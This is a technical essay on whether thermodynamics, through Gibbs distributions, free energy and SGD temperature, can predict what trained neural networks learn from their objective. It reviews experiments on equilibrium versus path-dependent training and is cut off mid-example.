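# When thermodynamics is a good model for predicting trained networks from their objective

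## What the analogy claims and the physics it borrows

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable parameters, called weights. To train it, a computer runs the network on examples, scores the outputs with a loss (a number that is high when the outputs are bad), and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. It repeats this thousands or millions of times. Engineers choose the loss, the data, the architecture and a few settings such as the step size, but they don't choose the weights. Working out from the weights what the trained network will do is slow and often inconclusive.

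A litre of air holds more than 10²² molecules. Nineteenth-century physicists could not track them all, but they could predict the air's pressure from its temperature and density. Thermodynamics describes matter through such summary quantities, and statistical physics explains why so few of them are enough. Some researchers hope for a similar shortcut in machine learning, called objective-level prediction, which means predicting what a trained network does or represents from its training objective, data and general settings, without inspecting its weights or circuits.

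Thermodynamics is one possible justification for predicting a trained network's behaviour from its objective, but people can also reason from the objective without using physics, as they did in the clearest example of such a prediction.

### Predicting errors from next-word prediction

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, are trained mostly to predict the next word of a text from the words before it, a task called autoregression. In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) asked how this training would affect a model when people use it for other tasks. Biologists reason the same way when they expect a bird that buries thousands of seeds a year to have a good memory for places. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025) classes the approach as computational-level analysis, which explains a system by the problem it solves, without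 describing its internal mechanism.

A model selects the output with the highest probability given the input, and by Bayes' rule P(output | input) is proportional to P(input | output) × P(output). A shift cipher moves every letter of a message a fixed number of places along the alphabet. Only one plain text fits the encoded message, so P(input | output) should settle the answer. But a network learns that factor imperfectly, so several candidate texts retain some probability, and P(output), which measures how ordinary a text is regardless of the cipher, shifts the result towards ordinary sentences. Accuracy should therefore fall when the right answer is an unusual text, even in a task where probability should not matter. McCoy and colleagues also predicted that models would do worse on rare tasks than on equally complex common ones, because they have seen fewer examples, and that unusual inputs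 would reduce accuracy, though less than unusual outputs.

To test this, they took 100 sentences from a news site, replaced some words with improbable ones of the same length, and then shuffled the words. For example, "Are they now building a bridge of their own?" became "Are dogs yet climbing a jungle of their own?" before shuffling. GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time, decoded the cipher correctly 51% of the time when the answer was a probable sentence and 13% when it was improbable. It reversed a list of words with 97% accuracy when the answer was probable and 53% when it was improbable. On Pig Latin, a children's word game, it scored 42% with the usual rules and 23% with a rare variant. The published version, *Embers of autoregression show how large language models are shaped* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024), found the same pattern across five models and eleven tasks.

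These figures are now out of date, but the form of the prediction still matters. The argument predicts that one kind of example is harder than another, but the values 51 and 13 can't be derived from it. McCoy and colleagues said explicitly that they were not calling any task impossible for a language model, and they did not expect goals to explain every property of these systems.

Later tests support the ranking but show that it matters less in practice. In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, the same group (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024) tested o1-preview, an OpenAI model with additional training to reason step by step before answering. It did much better overall, but its accuracy on the cipher still ranged from 47% for the least probable answers to 92% for the most probable. Task frequency had a weaker effect, which appeared when the researchers made a task harder or in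 the amount of reasoning the model used. On acronyms, accuracy was 100% for the common variant and 99.9% for the rare one, but the model used far more reasoning on the rare one.

Some of the original errors have almost disappeared. When asked to count 29 letters, GPT-4 answered 30, which is a more common number in text. *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents* (2026) reports that six recent models counted letters correctly 80.3% of the time with reasoning off and 99.3% of the time with reasoning set to high. The experiment varied reasoning but not how common the answer was, so we can't determine from it whether the underlying bias is gone or reasoning merely corrects for it.

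Models still struggle with rare tasks under some conditions. *EsoLang-Bench* (Sharma and Chopra, 2026) posed the same 80 programming problems in ordinary and in deliberately obscure programming languages. The best models solved all of them in Python or JavaScript and between 0 and 11% in the obscure languages. This comparison is less clean than the cipher, because the obscure languages are hard by design as well as rare. The gap also depends heavily on tools. *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages* (Sharma, Thorat and Chopra, 2026) let models edit files and run code, and GPT-5.4 at its highest reasoning setting solved 99.7% of the problems across four of the languages. It often wrote a Python program that generated the obscure code, in effect turning a rare task into a common one. When agents could not use this method, the two strongest solved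 only 27 and 29 of the 80 problems in Brainfuck, a language with eight commands.

So a prediction from the objective holds for a stated objective and stated conditions of use. McCoy and colleagues made the point about the objective themselves, saying that a full analysis has to include every kind of optimisation a model has gone through, not just next-word prediction. Their method has no way to derive a number from an objective, or to choose between two solutions that meet it equally well, and the analogy borrows from physics to fill that gap.

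### Why a gas needs so few variables

A microstate of a gas specifies the position and velocity of every molecule. A macrostate describes the gas by a few summary quantities, such as temperature, pressure and volume. An enormous number of microstates fit any one macrostate, and a gas constantly passes from one microstate to another while its macrostate stays the same.

Suppose the gas has exchanged heat with surroundings at a steady temperature T for a long time. The probability of finding it in microstate i, with energy Eᵢ, then follows the Gibbs distribution:

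pᵢ ∝ exp(−Eᵢ/T)

Here T is in units of energy, which removes a constant from the formula. A microstate whose energy is higher by T is about 2.7 times less probable, and one whose energy is higher by 10T is about 22,000 times less probable. At a given temperature, a microstate's relative probability depends only on its energy, not on how the gas reached it. This makes the formula attractive to anyone who wants to make predictions without knowing the history.

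Low energy is not the only thing that counts, because there may be few microstates with low energy and very many with slightly more. Entropy measures this. It is the average of −log p, and it grows as probability spreads over more microstates. Free energy combines the two:

F = U − T × entropy

where U is the average energy. Of all possible distributions over microstates, the Gibbs distribution has the lowest free energy. The proof is short. The free energy of any other distribution exceeds the minimum by T times its Kullback–Leibler divergence from the Gibbs distribution, a measure of mismatch that is never negative and is zero only when the two agree. At low temperature the energy term dominates and the system sits near its lowest energies. As the temperature rises, the number of available microstates matters more.

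These are only probabilities, but a gas seems to behave with certainty because it has so many molecules. In 100 coin tosses, the share of heads typically differs from one half by 5 percentage points, and in a million tosses by 0.05 points. The relative size of fluctuations falls as one over the square root of the number of parts, provided the parts don't depend too strongly on one another, and is negligible for 10²² molecules. The thermodynamic limit is the limit in which the number of parts goes to infinity and these fluctuations vanish. A quantity is self-averaging if it takes nearly the same value in every large sample, or in every run of a large system.

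A large system can have predictable summary quantities without having settled into a Gibbs distribution. For example, the fraction of heads in a long series of coin tosses self-averages, although the tosses have no temperature. Much of the disagreement over neural networks concerns this possibility.

### The dictionary between physics and training

The translation into machine learning is fairly standard. *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics* (Huang and Deng, 2026) gives most of the entries below.

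| In a gas | In training |
|---|---|
| Microstate | The value of every weight |
| Energy of a microstate | The training loss at those weights |
| Macrostate | Summary quantities such as loss or accuracy |
| Temperature | The strength of the noise in training |
| Entropy | The spread of the probability distribution over weights |
| Thermodynamic limit | A network with very many weights |
| Pressure and volume | Weight decay, and half the squared length of the list of weights |

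The last row comes from Sadrtdinov, Lobacheva and colleagues (2025), in *Can Stationary Distributions of Scale-Invariant Neural Networks Be Described by the Thermodynamics*. They studied networks in which multiplying all the weights by the same number leaves the output unchanged. Weight decay pulls weights towards zero, so stronger decay squeezes them into a smaller radius, much as pressure squeezes a gas. With idealised noise, they recovered exactly the ideal gas law, in which pressure times volume equals temperature times a constant. This is surprising because molecules in an ideal gas do not interact, whereas a network's weights depend strongly on one another.

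Huang and Deng warn against taking the analogy too literally. The loss depends on the data and can change with the training protocol, so it is not an energy in the strict physical sense. Temperature has two definitions in this literature. In one, it is calculated from the training algorithm's settings. In the other, used in *SGD as Free Energy Minimization* (Sadrtdinov, Klimov and colleagues, 2025), it is inferred from finished runs as the rate at which loss rises with entropy when the learning rate changes. The two definitions agree for a true Gibbs distribution.

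### Training as drift plus noise

Where does a network get a temperature? The usual training method is stochastic gradient descent (SGD). The gradient is the list of slopes of the loss along each weight, and computing it over all the data is expensive, so SGD estimates it from a random batch of S examples. It then moves the weights against that estimate by a step proportional to the learning rate η:

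new weights = old weights − η × (gradient on the batch)

The batch gradient equals the true gradient plus a random error. If the gradients of single examples have variance σ² in every direction, the average over a batch of S examples has variance σ²/S, so a single step with learning rate η adds a random displacement of variance η²σ²/S.

Now let each step count as a time η, so that one unit of time contains 1/η steps. Over that unit the systematic part of the steps adds up to the downhill slope of the loss, and the random parts add up to a variance of ησ²/S. With θ for the weights, L for the loss and dW for standard random noise, this becomes

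dθ = −∇L(θ) dt + √(ησ²/S) dW

The first term is drift and the second is noise. Physicists use the same equation, the overdamped Langevin equation, for a small particle sliding downhill in a warm fluid. There the noise has variance 2T per unit of time. Setting 2T equal to ησ²/S gives

T = ησ²/(2S)

The effective temperature of SGD is proportional to the learning rate divided by the batch size, so doubling both leaves it unchanged. Adding momentum, which carries part of each step into the next, raises it.

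Let p be the probability density over weights. Drift carries probability toward lower loss and noise spreads it out, so the net flow is −p∇L − T∇p. This flow is zero everywhere when p is proportional to exp(−L/T), which is the Gibbs distribution with loss in place of energy.

The derivation needs small steps and noise of the same strength in every direction and at every point. Smith and Le (2017), in *A Bayesian Perspective on Generalization and Stochastic Gradient Descent*, already stated the second condition, and real SGD noise does not meet it. They trained a small network on 1,000 images of handwritten digits and found that the batch size with the best test accuracy rose in proportion to the learning rate, over a hundredfold range. This is good evidence that the ratio η/S measures the strength of the noise, but it does not support a Gibbs distribution, because the ratio would set the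 strength of the noise whether or not the weights settled into that distribution.

### Two minima with the same loss

The Gibbs distribution predicts which solutions are more likely, which the objective alone often cannot do. Suppose two minima, regions of weight space where the loss bottoms out, have exactly the same lowest loss, but in each of 100 directions the curvature of the loss is 1.2 times as large around one as around the other. The loss by itself gives no reason to prefer either.

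Near a minimum the loss is roughly L₀ + ½Σhᵢxᵢ², where L₀ is the lowest value, xᵢ the distance moved in direction i and hᵢ the curvature in that direction. The total probability of the region is proportional to the integral of exp(−L/T) over its weights. Each direction contributes a factor √(2πT/hᵢ), so the total is proportional to exp(−L₀/T) divided by the square root of the product of the curvatures. Smith and Le use the same expression, at T = 1, to explain why noisy training might favour broad minima.

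With a single direction, the wider minimum is more probable by a factor of √1.2, or about 10%. With 100 directions, the factor is 1.2⁵⁰, or roughly 9,100. The natural logarithm of 9,100 is about 9.1, so the narrower minimum would need a loss lower by 9.1T to be equally probable. In free-energy terms, the wider minimum's greater entropy offsets 9.1T of loss.

That is a modest amount. At temperature T, jitter adds T/2 to the average loss for each direction, or 50T for 100 directions, and the loss at any moment typically differs from its average by about 7T. So a difference barely visible in a noisy loss curve can cancel odds of thousands to one. The offset also grows with the number of directions, and with a million instead of 100 it would be about 91,000T. In a gas, energy and entropy both grow with the number of molecules, but a training loss is an average over examples and need not grow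 with the number of weights. In a big network, even a low temperature could therefore let width outweigh loss.

Extending this reasoning leads to the volume hypothesis, which claims that the probability of training finding a solution is set by the share of weight space that solution occupies. But the odds of 9,100 to 1 apply only once the distribution has settled, and they don't show how long that takes. If a ridge of height ΔL separates the two minima, the time to cross it under uniform noise grows as exp(ΔL/T). A ridge of height 20T multiplies the waiting time by nearly half a billion, so a run that starts on the narrow side will very likely end there.

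### Four physical situations

Whether the Gibbs formula applies depends on the physical state of the system, and a flat loss curve does not identify it.

Equilibrium is the simplest case. A sealed flask that has stood in a room overnight is in equilibrium because its macrostate no longer changes and nothing flows. For a network, equilibrium would require two conditions. The distribution over weights would have to be stationary, meaning that it no longer changes as training continues, and training would have to satisfy detailed balance, meaning that every transition between two states is as frequent as its reverse. If the noise is also uniform, the loss and temperature determine the probability of every weight setting.

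A metal bar with one end in boiling water and the other in ice also reaches a constant condition, but heat flows through it the whole time. This is a non-equilibrium steady state. In a network, the distribution over weights would be stationary while probability kept circulating, so some loops through weight space would be more frequent in one direction than in the other. Huang and Deng expect SGD to reach such a state often because its noise is uneven. Prediction may still be possible, but it requires knowing the noise as well as the loss. Training then tends to minimise an effective objective, which can differ from the loss the engineers wrote down. Large steps can produce such a difference even without noise. For gradient descent on the full data, Huang and Deng give a correction that adds a penalty on steep gradients, in proportion to the learning rate.

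A system is in local equilibrium when its fast motions have settled but its slow ones have not. Air in a tyre with a slow leak, for example, has one well-defined pressure at each moment, though the pressure falls over the day. Large networks often have long valleys of nearly constant loss, and the weights can settle quickly across such a valley while still drifting along it. Huang and Deng describe this pattern for a variant of SGD that adds fresh random errors to the labels during training. An equilibrium formula can then predict the fast fluctuations around the current position, but predicting the position itself requires a law for the drift or knowledge of the starting point.

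Finally, the system may not have settled. A drop of ink still spreading through water is in a transient state, and its shape depends on where it fell and how long ago. Sadrtdinov, Klimov and colleagues trained small image classifiers for 1.6 million steps, but at the smallest learning rates loss and entropy had still not levelled off, so they excluded those runs from their temperature estimates.

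### What has to hold, and who thinks it does

The full analogy requires four conditions. Training must converge, meaning it runs long enough that the starting point no longer matters. The loss must determine the settled state, regardless of the details of the noise. A single run must be ergodic, meaning that over a long time it visits states in the proportions given by the equilibrium distribution, though how much ergodicity justifies is debated even for gases. The network must have enough degrees of freedom for the quantities of interest to self-average. Each condition can fail separately, and different predictions need different ones.

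Researchers disagree about which of these assumptions hold. On the equilibrium view, training settles into something close to a Gibbs distribution, so loss and temperature determine which solutions are likely. On the historical view, the final model depends on the details and order of training (path dependence), so no formula in the loss alone can predict it. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) develops a third view, "learning mechanics", in which training obeys mathematical laws that describe coarse statistics of the process and do not require equilibrium.

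## The view that training samples from an equilibrium distribution

On the equilibrium view, training draws a network at random from a distribution that we can write down before training starts. The objective, the architecture and a temperature determine that distribution. The starting weights, the order of the batches and the path through weight space affect only which network is drawn, so we can ignore them when making predictions.

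The Gibbs distribution gives probabilities for weight settings, but people usually care about what a network does, and a great many weight settings do the same thing. Take a function f, meaning a complete rule from inputs to outputs, and add up the probabilities of all the weight settings that compute it:

P(f) ∝ vol(f) × exp(−L(f)/T)

Here vol(f) is the share of weight space that computes f, and L(f) is its training loss. If several functions fit the training data equally well, the exponential is the same for all of them and only their volumes differ.

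Bayesian statistics gives the same formula. Before any training, vol(f) is the probability that a network with randomly drawn weights computes f, so it serves as a prior. The training data then eliminate every function that does not fit them and leave the relative odds of the others unchanged. If one random network in a thousand computes f, one in a billion computes g, and both functions fit the data, training should produce f a million times as often as g.

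This would also explain an old puzzle. Large networks have enough weights to memorise images with random labels, so almost all the functions they could use to fit a real training set do badly on new images, yet trained networks usually do well. In *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* (2020), Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues argue that the prior explains this. Earlier work by some of the same researchers had found that the probability of a random network computing a function falls roughly exponentially with the function's complexity, measured by the length of its shortest description. If simple functions take up nearly all the volume of weight space, and real data follow fairly simple rules, then almost any method that finds a perfect fit will generalise, and SGD needs no special preference for good solutions.

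### Trained networks compared with random ones

Mingard and colleagues tested the idea by estimating how often training finds a given function and how often a random network that fits the training data would compute the same function. Their main task was to tell even from odd handwritten digits, using 10,000 images for training and another 100 for testing. They identified each function by the labels it gives to the test images, which form a string of 100 zeros and ones. About 1.3 × 10³⁰ such strings exist, and a large network can fit the training images while producing any of them.

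To estimate the training probability, they drew random starting weights, trained until the first epoch (a full pass through the data) with no training errors, recorded the string of 100 test labels and started again. They trained between 10,000 and a million networks in each experiment and counted how often each string appeared.

The other probability is harder to estimate, because sampling random weights until some classify 10,000 images correctly would take far too long. But a very wide network with random weights behaves like a Gaussian process, meaning that its outputs on any set of inputs follow a joint normal distribution, with correlations that depend on the architecture and the inputs. Conditioning such a distribution on known values is a standard calculation, so with a squared-error loss, Mingard and colleagues could draw a million samples from the posterior without training a network.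 The more common cross-entropy loss required a further approximation and gave a somewhat looser match.

The two probabilities typically agreed to within a factor of ten, which is a small difference compared with the range of probabilities, since the average function has a probability of about 10⁻³⁰. The same few tens of functions made up 90% of the probability in both samples. Overall, 913 functions appeared in both, accounting for 97.7% of the trained networks and 99.96% of the draws from the Gaussian process. Average test error was 1.88% for the trained networks and 1.61% for the Gaussian process. Mingard and colleagues found similar correlations for pictures of clothing, film reviews and radar measurements, for convolutional and recurrent networks, and for several variants of SGD.

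This is weaker evidence than 913 separate agreements would be, because the same experiments showed that errors on different test images are nearly independent. The probability of a whole string is therefore roughly a product of 100 separate error rates, and most of the match would follow if trained networks and Gaussian processes merely tended to misclassify the same images. The result is still substantial, but it is limited to small two-class problems with at most 100 test examples. Larger test sets are impractical with this method, since doubling the test set roughly squares the number of networks one has to train.

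The "almost" in the title *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler? Well, almost* refers to differences that the paper describes as second-order. With cross-entropy loss and Adam, a variant of SGD, test error was 1.13% at a batch size of 32, 2.20% at 128 and 2.67% at 512. Raising the learning rate fourfold at batch size 512 lowered the error to 2.14% and gave the most probable functions nearly the same probabilities as at batch size 128, as expected if the ratio of learning rate to batch size acts as a temperature. With squared-error loss, however, larger batches improved accuracy. Among the optimisers, Adam and Adagrad gave very similar distributions, as did RMSprop and Adadelta, but the two pairs differed noticeably from each other.

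These corrections are small on a scale of thirty orders of magnitude, but they matter to an engineer because the larger batch more than doubled the error rate. Mingard and colleagues accept this. They think the prior explains why large networks generalise at all, while the optimiser's settings help to explain why one well-built network does better than another.

### Runs that stopped too early to equilibrate

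Long equilibration can't be the reason for this match. Mingard and colleagues stopped most of their runs at the first epoch without training errors, long before a noisy process could have explored weight space and settled into a Gibbs distribution. They continued some runs until 64 error-free epochs had passed, and the match was about as good. But at their usual batch size that is only about 20,000 steps, and some of the small image classifiers of Sadrtdinov, Klimov and colleagues had not settled after 1.6 million.

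Mingard and colleagues offer a different explanation. The basin of attraction of a function is the set of starting weights from which training leads to it. A function that occupies an enormous region of weight space will probably have an enormous basin, because more starting points lie in or near that region. Training would then find functions roughly in proportion to their volume on its first descent, without exploring weight space further.

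The argument works only if volumes differ enormously. Suppose an optimiser's peculiarities make each basin effectively up to 100 times larger or smaller than its volume. If two functions differ in volume by a factor of 10²⁰, training will still find the larger one far more often, but if they differ by a factor of ten, it can find the smaller one more often. Mingard and colleagues tested this by randomising 20% of the training labels, which makes the posterior much less lopsided. The match between the posterior and the trained networks largely broke down. Functions that appeared in both samples made up 99.3% of the posterior but only 24.3% of the trained networks, and average test error was 13.4% after training against 5.8% for the Gaussian process.

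Mingard and colleagues compare the effect to the "arrival of the frequent" in evolutionary biology. Many genetic sequences fold into the same RNA shape, and evolution tends to find the shapes with the most sequences because it reaches them first. That process never reaches a steady state. They suggest that this kind of analysis may suit their networks better than equilibrium physics, whose assumptions may hold only on "prohibitively long time-scales".

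The best-known evidence for the equilibrium view therefore supports its prediction better than its physical explanation. This may not matter to someone who only wants to know which function a network will learn, but the two explanations lead to different expectations. If basins explain the match, there is no reason to expect it to improve with longer training, or to expect a formula containing a temperature to describe the result. The experiment also tests the volume hypothesis only indirectly, since it uses an infinitely wide network as a proxy for the volume of the real one.

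### Temperature and entropy in long runs

Testing for equilibrium requires training until the summary quantities stop changing. In *SGD as Free Energy Minimization*, Sadrtdinov and colleagues did this for image classifiers at many fixed learning rates. Practitioners have long known that at a fixed learning rate the loss often plateaus above its minimum, and that a higher rate gives a higher plateau. The paper proposes that this happens because SGD minimises free energy, at a temperature that rises with the learning rate.

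The test is weaker than it sounds because Sadrtdinov and colleagues inferred T from the finished runs. They chose the value that puts the minimum of the free energy at the measured loss and entropy, so the minimisation holds by construction. The test therefore only checks whether such a T exists and whether it rises steadily with the learning rate. In effect, each additional unit of entropy must raise the loss by more than the previous one did. The Gibbs distribution has this property, but other distributions could have it too.

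A small network that could not memorise its training images passed the test across a wide range of learning rates. A network eight times as wide, which could memorise them, passed at moderate rates, but at low rates its loss and entropy kept falling together and the inferred temperature decayed towards zero.

A toy model in the same paper explains the difference. The weights are a point on a globe, and each training example has zero loss along one great circle. Two great circles always cross, so with two examples SGD can reach a point where both losses and both gradients are zero, and the noise vanishes. Three great circles generally have no common point, so with three examples at least one gradient is always non-zero and the noise never stops. The usual formula for temperature assumes noise of constant strength, but in a network that can fit every example perfectly, the noise dies out as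 the fit improves, and the temperature falls with it. Sadrtdinov and colleagues point out that many large foundation models cannot memorise their huge datasets, which would put them in the same regime as the small network. Their experiments covered only image classifiers trained with plain SGD at one batch size.

The ideal-gas description goes further, because it derives temperature from the settings. In the networks it covers, rescaling all the weights leaves the output unchanged, so the gradient has no component along the list of weights. Each noisy step is therefore at right angles to it and, by Pythagoras's theorem, makes it slightly longer. Weight decay makes it shorter. Let r be the length, d the number of weights, λ the strength of weight decay, η the learning rate and σ² the variance of the gradient noise in each direction when r = 1. Gradients shrink as 1/r, so a step adds about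 η²σ²(d−1)/r² to the squared length, while weight decay removes about 2ηλr². The two balance when

λ × r²/2 = (d−1)/2 × ησ²/(2r²)

Weight decay is again the pressure p and r²/2 is the volume V. Sadrtdinov and colleagues define the temperature T as ησ²/(2r²), which is ησ²/2 with the learning rate divided by r², because a step of a given size turns a long vector less than a short one. The balance is then the ideal gas law, pV = RT, with (d−1)/2 in place of the gas constant R.

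The loss function no longer appears in this calculation. A network could obey the gas law without having learned anything, so confirming the law is weak evidence about which solutions training tends to reach. The paper itself treats the measured length mainly as a sanity check.

The prediction about entropy is more informative. In thermodynamics, equations called Maxwell relations link how entropy responds to one variable with how another variable responds to a third. Here, the change in entropy per unit of log η, minus the change per unit of log λ, should equal (d−1)/2. The balance above makes r proportional to the fourth root of η/λ, which alone contributes (d−1)/2 to this difference. The relation therefore holds if the spread of the weights over directions contributes nothing. That happens when the spread depends on η and λ only through their product, so that a single number is enough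 to describe it, as expected of a macrostate.

Sadrtdinov and colleagues checked this on a slimmed-down version of ResNet-18, a standard image classifier, with 43,692 weights. They trained it for a million steps at many combinations of learning rate and weight decay. The predicted difference is about 21,846, and after they smoothed their noisy entropy estimates, the largest discrepancy was about 3%. Each estimate used 1,000 snapshots of the weights, taken every 25 steps over 25,000 steps. Snapshots from such a short period show the spread within whatever region the run has reached, so the result is as compatible with local equilibrium as with equilibrium over the whole of weight space.

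Sadrtdinov and colleagues' four tests all succeeded in a three-dimensional simulation with noise of equal strength in every direction. One of them directly checked that the settled state has close to the lowest free energy of the states they compared. In real training the noise is uneven, and the energy in the formula is an unknown function of the loss and the noise, so they could run only the tests of length and entropy. A weaker assumption, that the total amount of noise stays constant, also failed in practice because the noise varied with the training settings.

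### How often SGD visits each minimum

A theorem now describes that unknown energy, at least in principle. Azizian, Iutzeler and colleagues (2024), in *What Is the Long-Run Distribution of Stochastic Gradient Descent?*, consider SGD running forever with a fixed learning rate η on a loss with many minima, maxima and saddle points. They group all the points where the gradient is zero into connected sets, and prove that when η is small, the fraction of time SGD spends near set i is approximately proportional to

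exp(−Eᵢ/η)

This has the form of the Gibbs distribution, with the learning rate as temperature. It also follows that SGD spends nearly all its time near these sets, and that for every saddle point or maximum, it visits some minimum exponentially more often.

The energy Eᵢ measures how unlikely the random errors needed to bring SGD to set i are. To move uphill, SGD needs a run of errors that point the wrong way, and the more unlikely the run, the higher the path's action. The action of a transition from one set to another is the smallest action of any path between them. To find Eᵢ, one draws an arrow out of every other set so that all routes eventually lead to i, then adds up the actions of the arrows. Eᵢ is the smallest total that any such arrangement gives.

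With only two minima, A and B, the energy of A is the minimum action needed to get from B to A, and the energy of B is the minimum action needed to get from A to B. If the noise is Gaussian with the same variance σ² everywhere, climbing a height ΔL takes an action of 2ΔL/σ². The height of the ridge between the minima then cancels, and the energies differ by 2/σ² times the difference in loss, which gives the ordinary Gibbs distribution at temperature ησ²/2.

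Uneven noise can make SGD spend more time near a minimum with higher loss. Suppose minimum A has loss 0, minimum B has loss 1 and the ridge between them has height 3. If the noise variance is 3 on A's side, the energy barrier to leaving A is 2 × 3/3 = 2. If it is 1 on B's side, the barrier to leaving B is 2 × 2/1 = 4. At a learning rate of 0.1, SGD then spends about e²⁰, or nearly half a billion, times as long near B as near A. Azizian and colleagues stress that the state of lowest energy need not be the lowest point of the loss. They also analyse noise that grows in proportion to the loss, which earlier experiments on deep networks suggest is realistic. In that case, the flatness of a minimum affects the share of time SGD spends near it more than its depth does.

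The theorem supports the equilibrium view under several conditions. It covers the discrete steps that computers take, which the usual continuous approximation does not describe reliably over very long times. But it requires noise in every direction at every point. A batch gradient is an average of gradients from individual training examples, so if a network has more weights than examples, the noise cannot point in every direction, and it may vanish at a perfect fit. Mingard and colleagues studied networks of this kind.

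The theorem also gives only the exponent. Under uniform noise, two minima with equal loss have equal energy even if their widths differ, so the theorem does not distinguish between them. But the volume argument is supposed to explain exactly this kind of choice among functions that all fit the data. The theorem also does not estimate how long SGD takes to reach its long-run distribution. Engineers usually lower the learning rate during training, and Azizian and colleagues note that if the rate falls to zero, ergodicity is lost and the outcome depends crucially on the starting point.

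### Predicting a transformer from loss and complexity

The most detailed predictions in this tradition don't use the physics of noise at all. *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) studies transformers, the type of network behind modern language models. Transformers can pick up a task from examples in their input without any change to their weights, which is called in-context learning. The paper examines which of two strategies a transformer would use to do this.

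In one of Wurgaft and colleagues' tasks, every training sequence consists of balls drawn from one of D urns, each with its own mix of colours, and the network has to predict the next ball. It can memorise the D urns and work out which one it is probably seeing, or it can generalise by estimating the mix from the colours drawn so far. Memorising gives better predictions on the training urns but requires storing all of them. Generalising is simpler and works on urns the network has never seen. They set up the same choice in two other tasks, linear regression and classification.

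They treat training as a gradual updating of the odds between the strategies. After N training steps,

log odds of memorising = γN^(1−α) × ΔL − ΔK

where ΔL is the advantage of memorising in average loss and ΔK is its disadvantage in complexity. To estimate complexity, they ran the code and data for each strategy through several file compressors, took the smallest result and raised it to a power β. The prediction for the network's output is an average of the two strategies' outputs, weighted by these odds.

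The formula closely resembles a comparison of free energies. A difference in free energy, divided by temperature, equals a loss term multiplied by 1/T, minus an entropy term. Here γN^(1−α) replaces 1/T, and complexity corresponds to negative entropy. Training then looks like slow cooling, with simplicity mattering most at first and low loss mattering most later.

Wurgaft and colleagues fitted the only free parameters, α, β and γ, to the outputs of some networks, then predicted the outputs of others with different amounts of training and different numbers of urns. They did not use the networks' weights. For linear regression, the predictions explained on average 97% of the variation in the networks' outputs. The average agreement was 0.92 in classification, and the average rank correlation was 0.97 in the urn task.

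The formula also predicts when a network will switch from counting to memorising. Setting the log odds to zero gives

N* = (ΔK / (γΔL))^(1/(1−α))

If α were 0.5, for example, doubling the complexity gap at the same loss advantage would quadruple the time to the switch. In the experiments, the switching time did grow faster than linearly with the number of urns, although the last two measured points departed from the predicted curve. Wider networks memorised more readily and had a smaller fitted β. This pattern was regular, but it means the three numbers fitted to one architecture don't automatically carry over to another.

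These predictions are much more specific than "rare answers are harder", and they come from the data, the objective and three fitted constants. They also depend on favourable conditions. The researchers knew in advance that two strategies would account for nearly all of the behaviour, and they tested the formula on sequences from the training tasks. They regard the link they draw between compressed file size and complexity for a transformer as a crucial limitation.

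The success does not show that training reaches equilibrium, either. The number of training steps appears in the formula, and the favoured strategy can change long after the network seems to have settled on one. In these tasks, we can predict the strategy without knowing the path training took, but we need to know how long the network has trained. The path may matter in other tasks. *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning* (2025) reports that a transformer trained on another task, which it could solve either from memory or from its context, ended up with a mixture of the two strategies. The strategies helped each other develop during training, and a formula that scores each strategy separately leaves out this interaction.

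## The view that the outcome depends on the history of training

According to the historical view, two networks can share an objective, a dataset and all their settings, and still differ in ways that only the history of their training explains. Naomi Saphra, who studies how language models develop, argued for this view in *Interpretability Creationism* (2023), an essay in The Gradient. She calls it "creationism" to explain a network from its final state alone, as people once explained animals' traits without knowing about evolution.

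Saphra thinks a trained network can contain the equivalent of a tailbone, a structure that formed early and no longer does anything useful. Her example in Quanta Magazine's *To Understand AI, Watch How It Evolves* (2025) is that image classifiers often contain neurons that respond strongly to only one class of picture, such as cats. These neurons look essential, but when researchers stop them from forming during training, the network performs better. The objective alone gives no reason to expect a structure that makes the network worse. But Saphra also told the magazine that early training sometimes has a large effect and sometimes, against expectation, has none.

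### What path dependence covers

Hebbar and Hubinger, in *Path dependence in ML inductive biases*, define path dependence as how sensitive a model's behaviour is to the details of the training process and its dynamics. They wrote for AI safety researchers, who want to know whether the result of a check made halfway through training still holds at the end.

Hebbar and Hubinger split path dependence into eight questions. Do runs differ when only the random seed changes, or when the set-up changes slightly? Do finished models fall into distinct clusters, and does a model stay in a cluster once it enters one? Does the half-trained model predict the final one, and do the effects of early interventions last? Do circuits, the groups of weights that carry out particular computations, survive to the end of training? Is there a closed-form rule for which solution training prefers? Hebbar and Hubinger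 suspect that the answers are correlated but don't prove it, and they take no position on how path-dependent training is.

For the thermodynamic analogy, the most important question is whether a closed-form rule can rank two finished solutions by inspecting them, for example by their share of weight space or the length of their shortest description. Without such a rule, one has to work out what the network learns in the first tenth of training, use that to work out the next tenth, and continue to the end. This method could still start from only the dataset and the architecture, so path dependence would not rule out prediction from the objective. But the prediction would have to go through the intermediate stages, which the Gibbs distribution allows one to skip.

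Readers of the post disagreed about what counts as path dependence. One pointed out that almost every random start could lead to the same solution while a brief change early in training led to a different one. Another accepted this but would not call it path dependence, since the path makes no difference to ordinary runs. The disagreement is partly about wording, but it also has a practical side, because engineers could ignore the path if they followed the standard recipe but not if they altered it midway. A third reader, Robert Kirk, doubted that one answer holds for all of machine learning and suggested asking about each training process separately. Hubinger agreed.

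### How early training can constrain later training

Even two steps of SGD give different results in different orders. After a step on batch A, the network computes the gradient on batch B at a slightly different point. To second order in the learning rate η, the two orders leave the weights apart by

η²(H_B g_A − H_A g_B)

where g is the gradient on a batch and H is the matrix of its second derivatives. This is a tiny distance, and its later growth depends on the loss surface. In a single bowl, further training shrinks it. Near a ridge between two valleys, further training can enlarge it until the two runs end in different places. *Training Memory in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) lists two other carriers of history, the optimiser's running averages of past gradients and the rule that selects the next examples, and finds no agreed way to tell the three apart.

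An early difference can have large effects only if something preserves it. One possibility is that a feature learned early removes the gradient that would have produced a competing feature. Suppose a network's output should equal 1 and is the sum of two pathways, A and B. Each pathway's output is the product of its weights, and the gradient on any weight is the remaining error times the other weights in the same pathway. The weights start at 0.1 in pathway A and 0.01 in pathway B.

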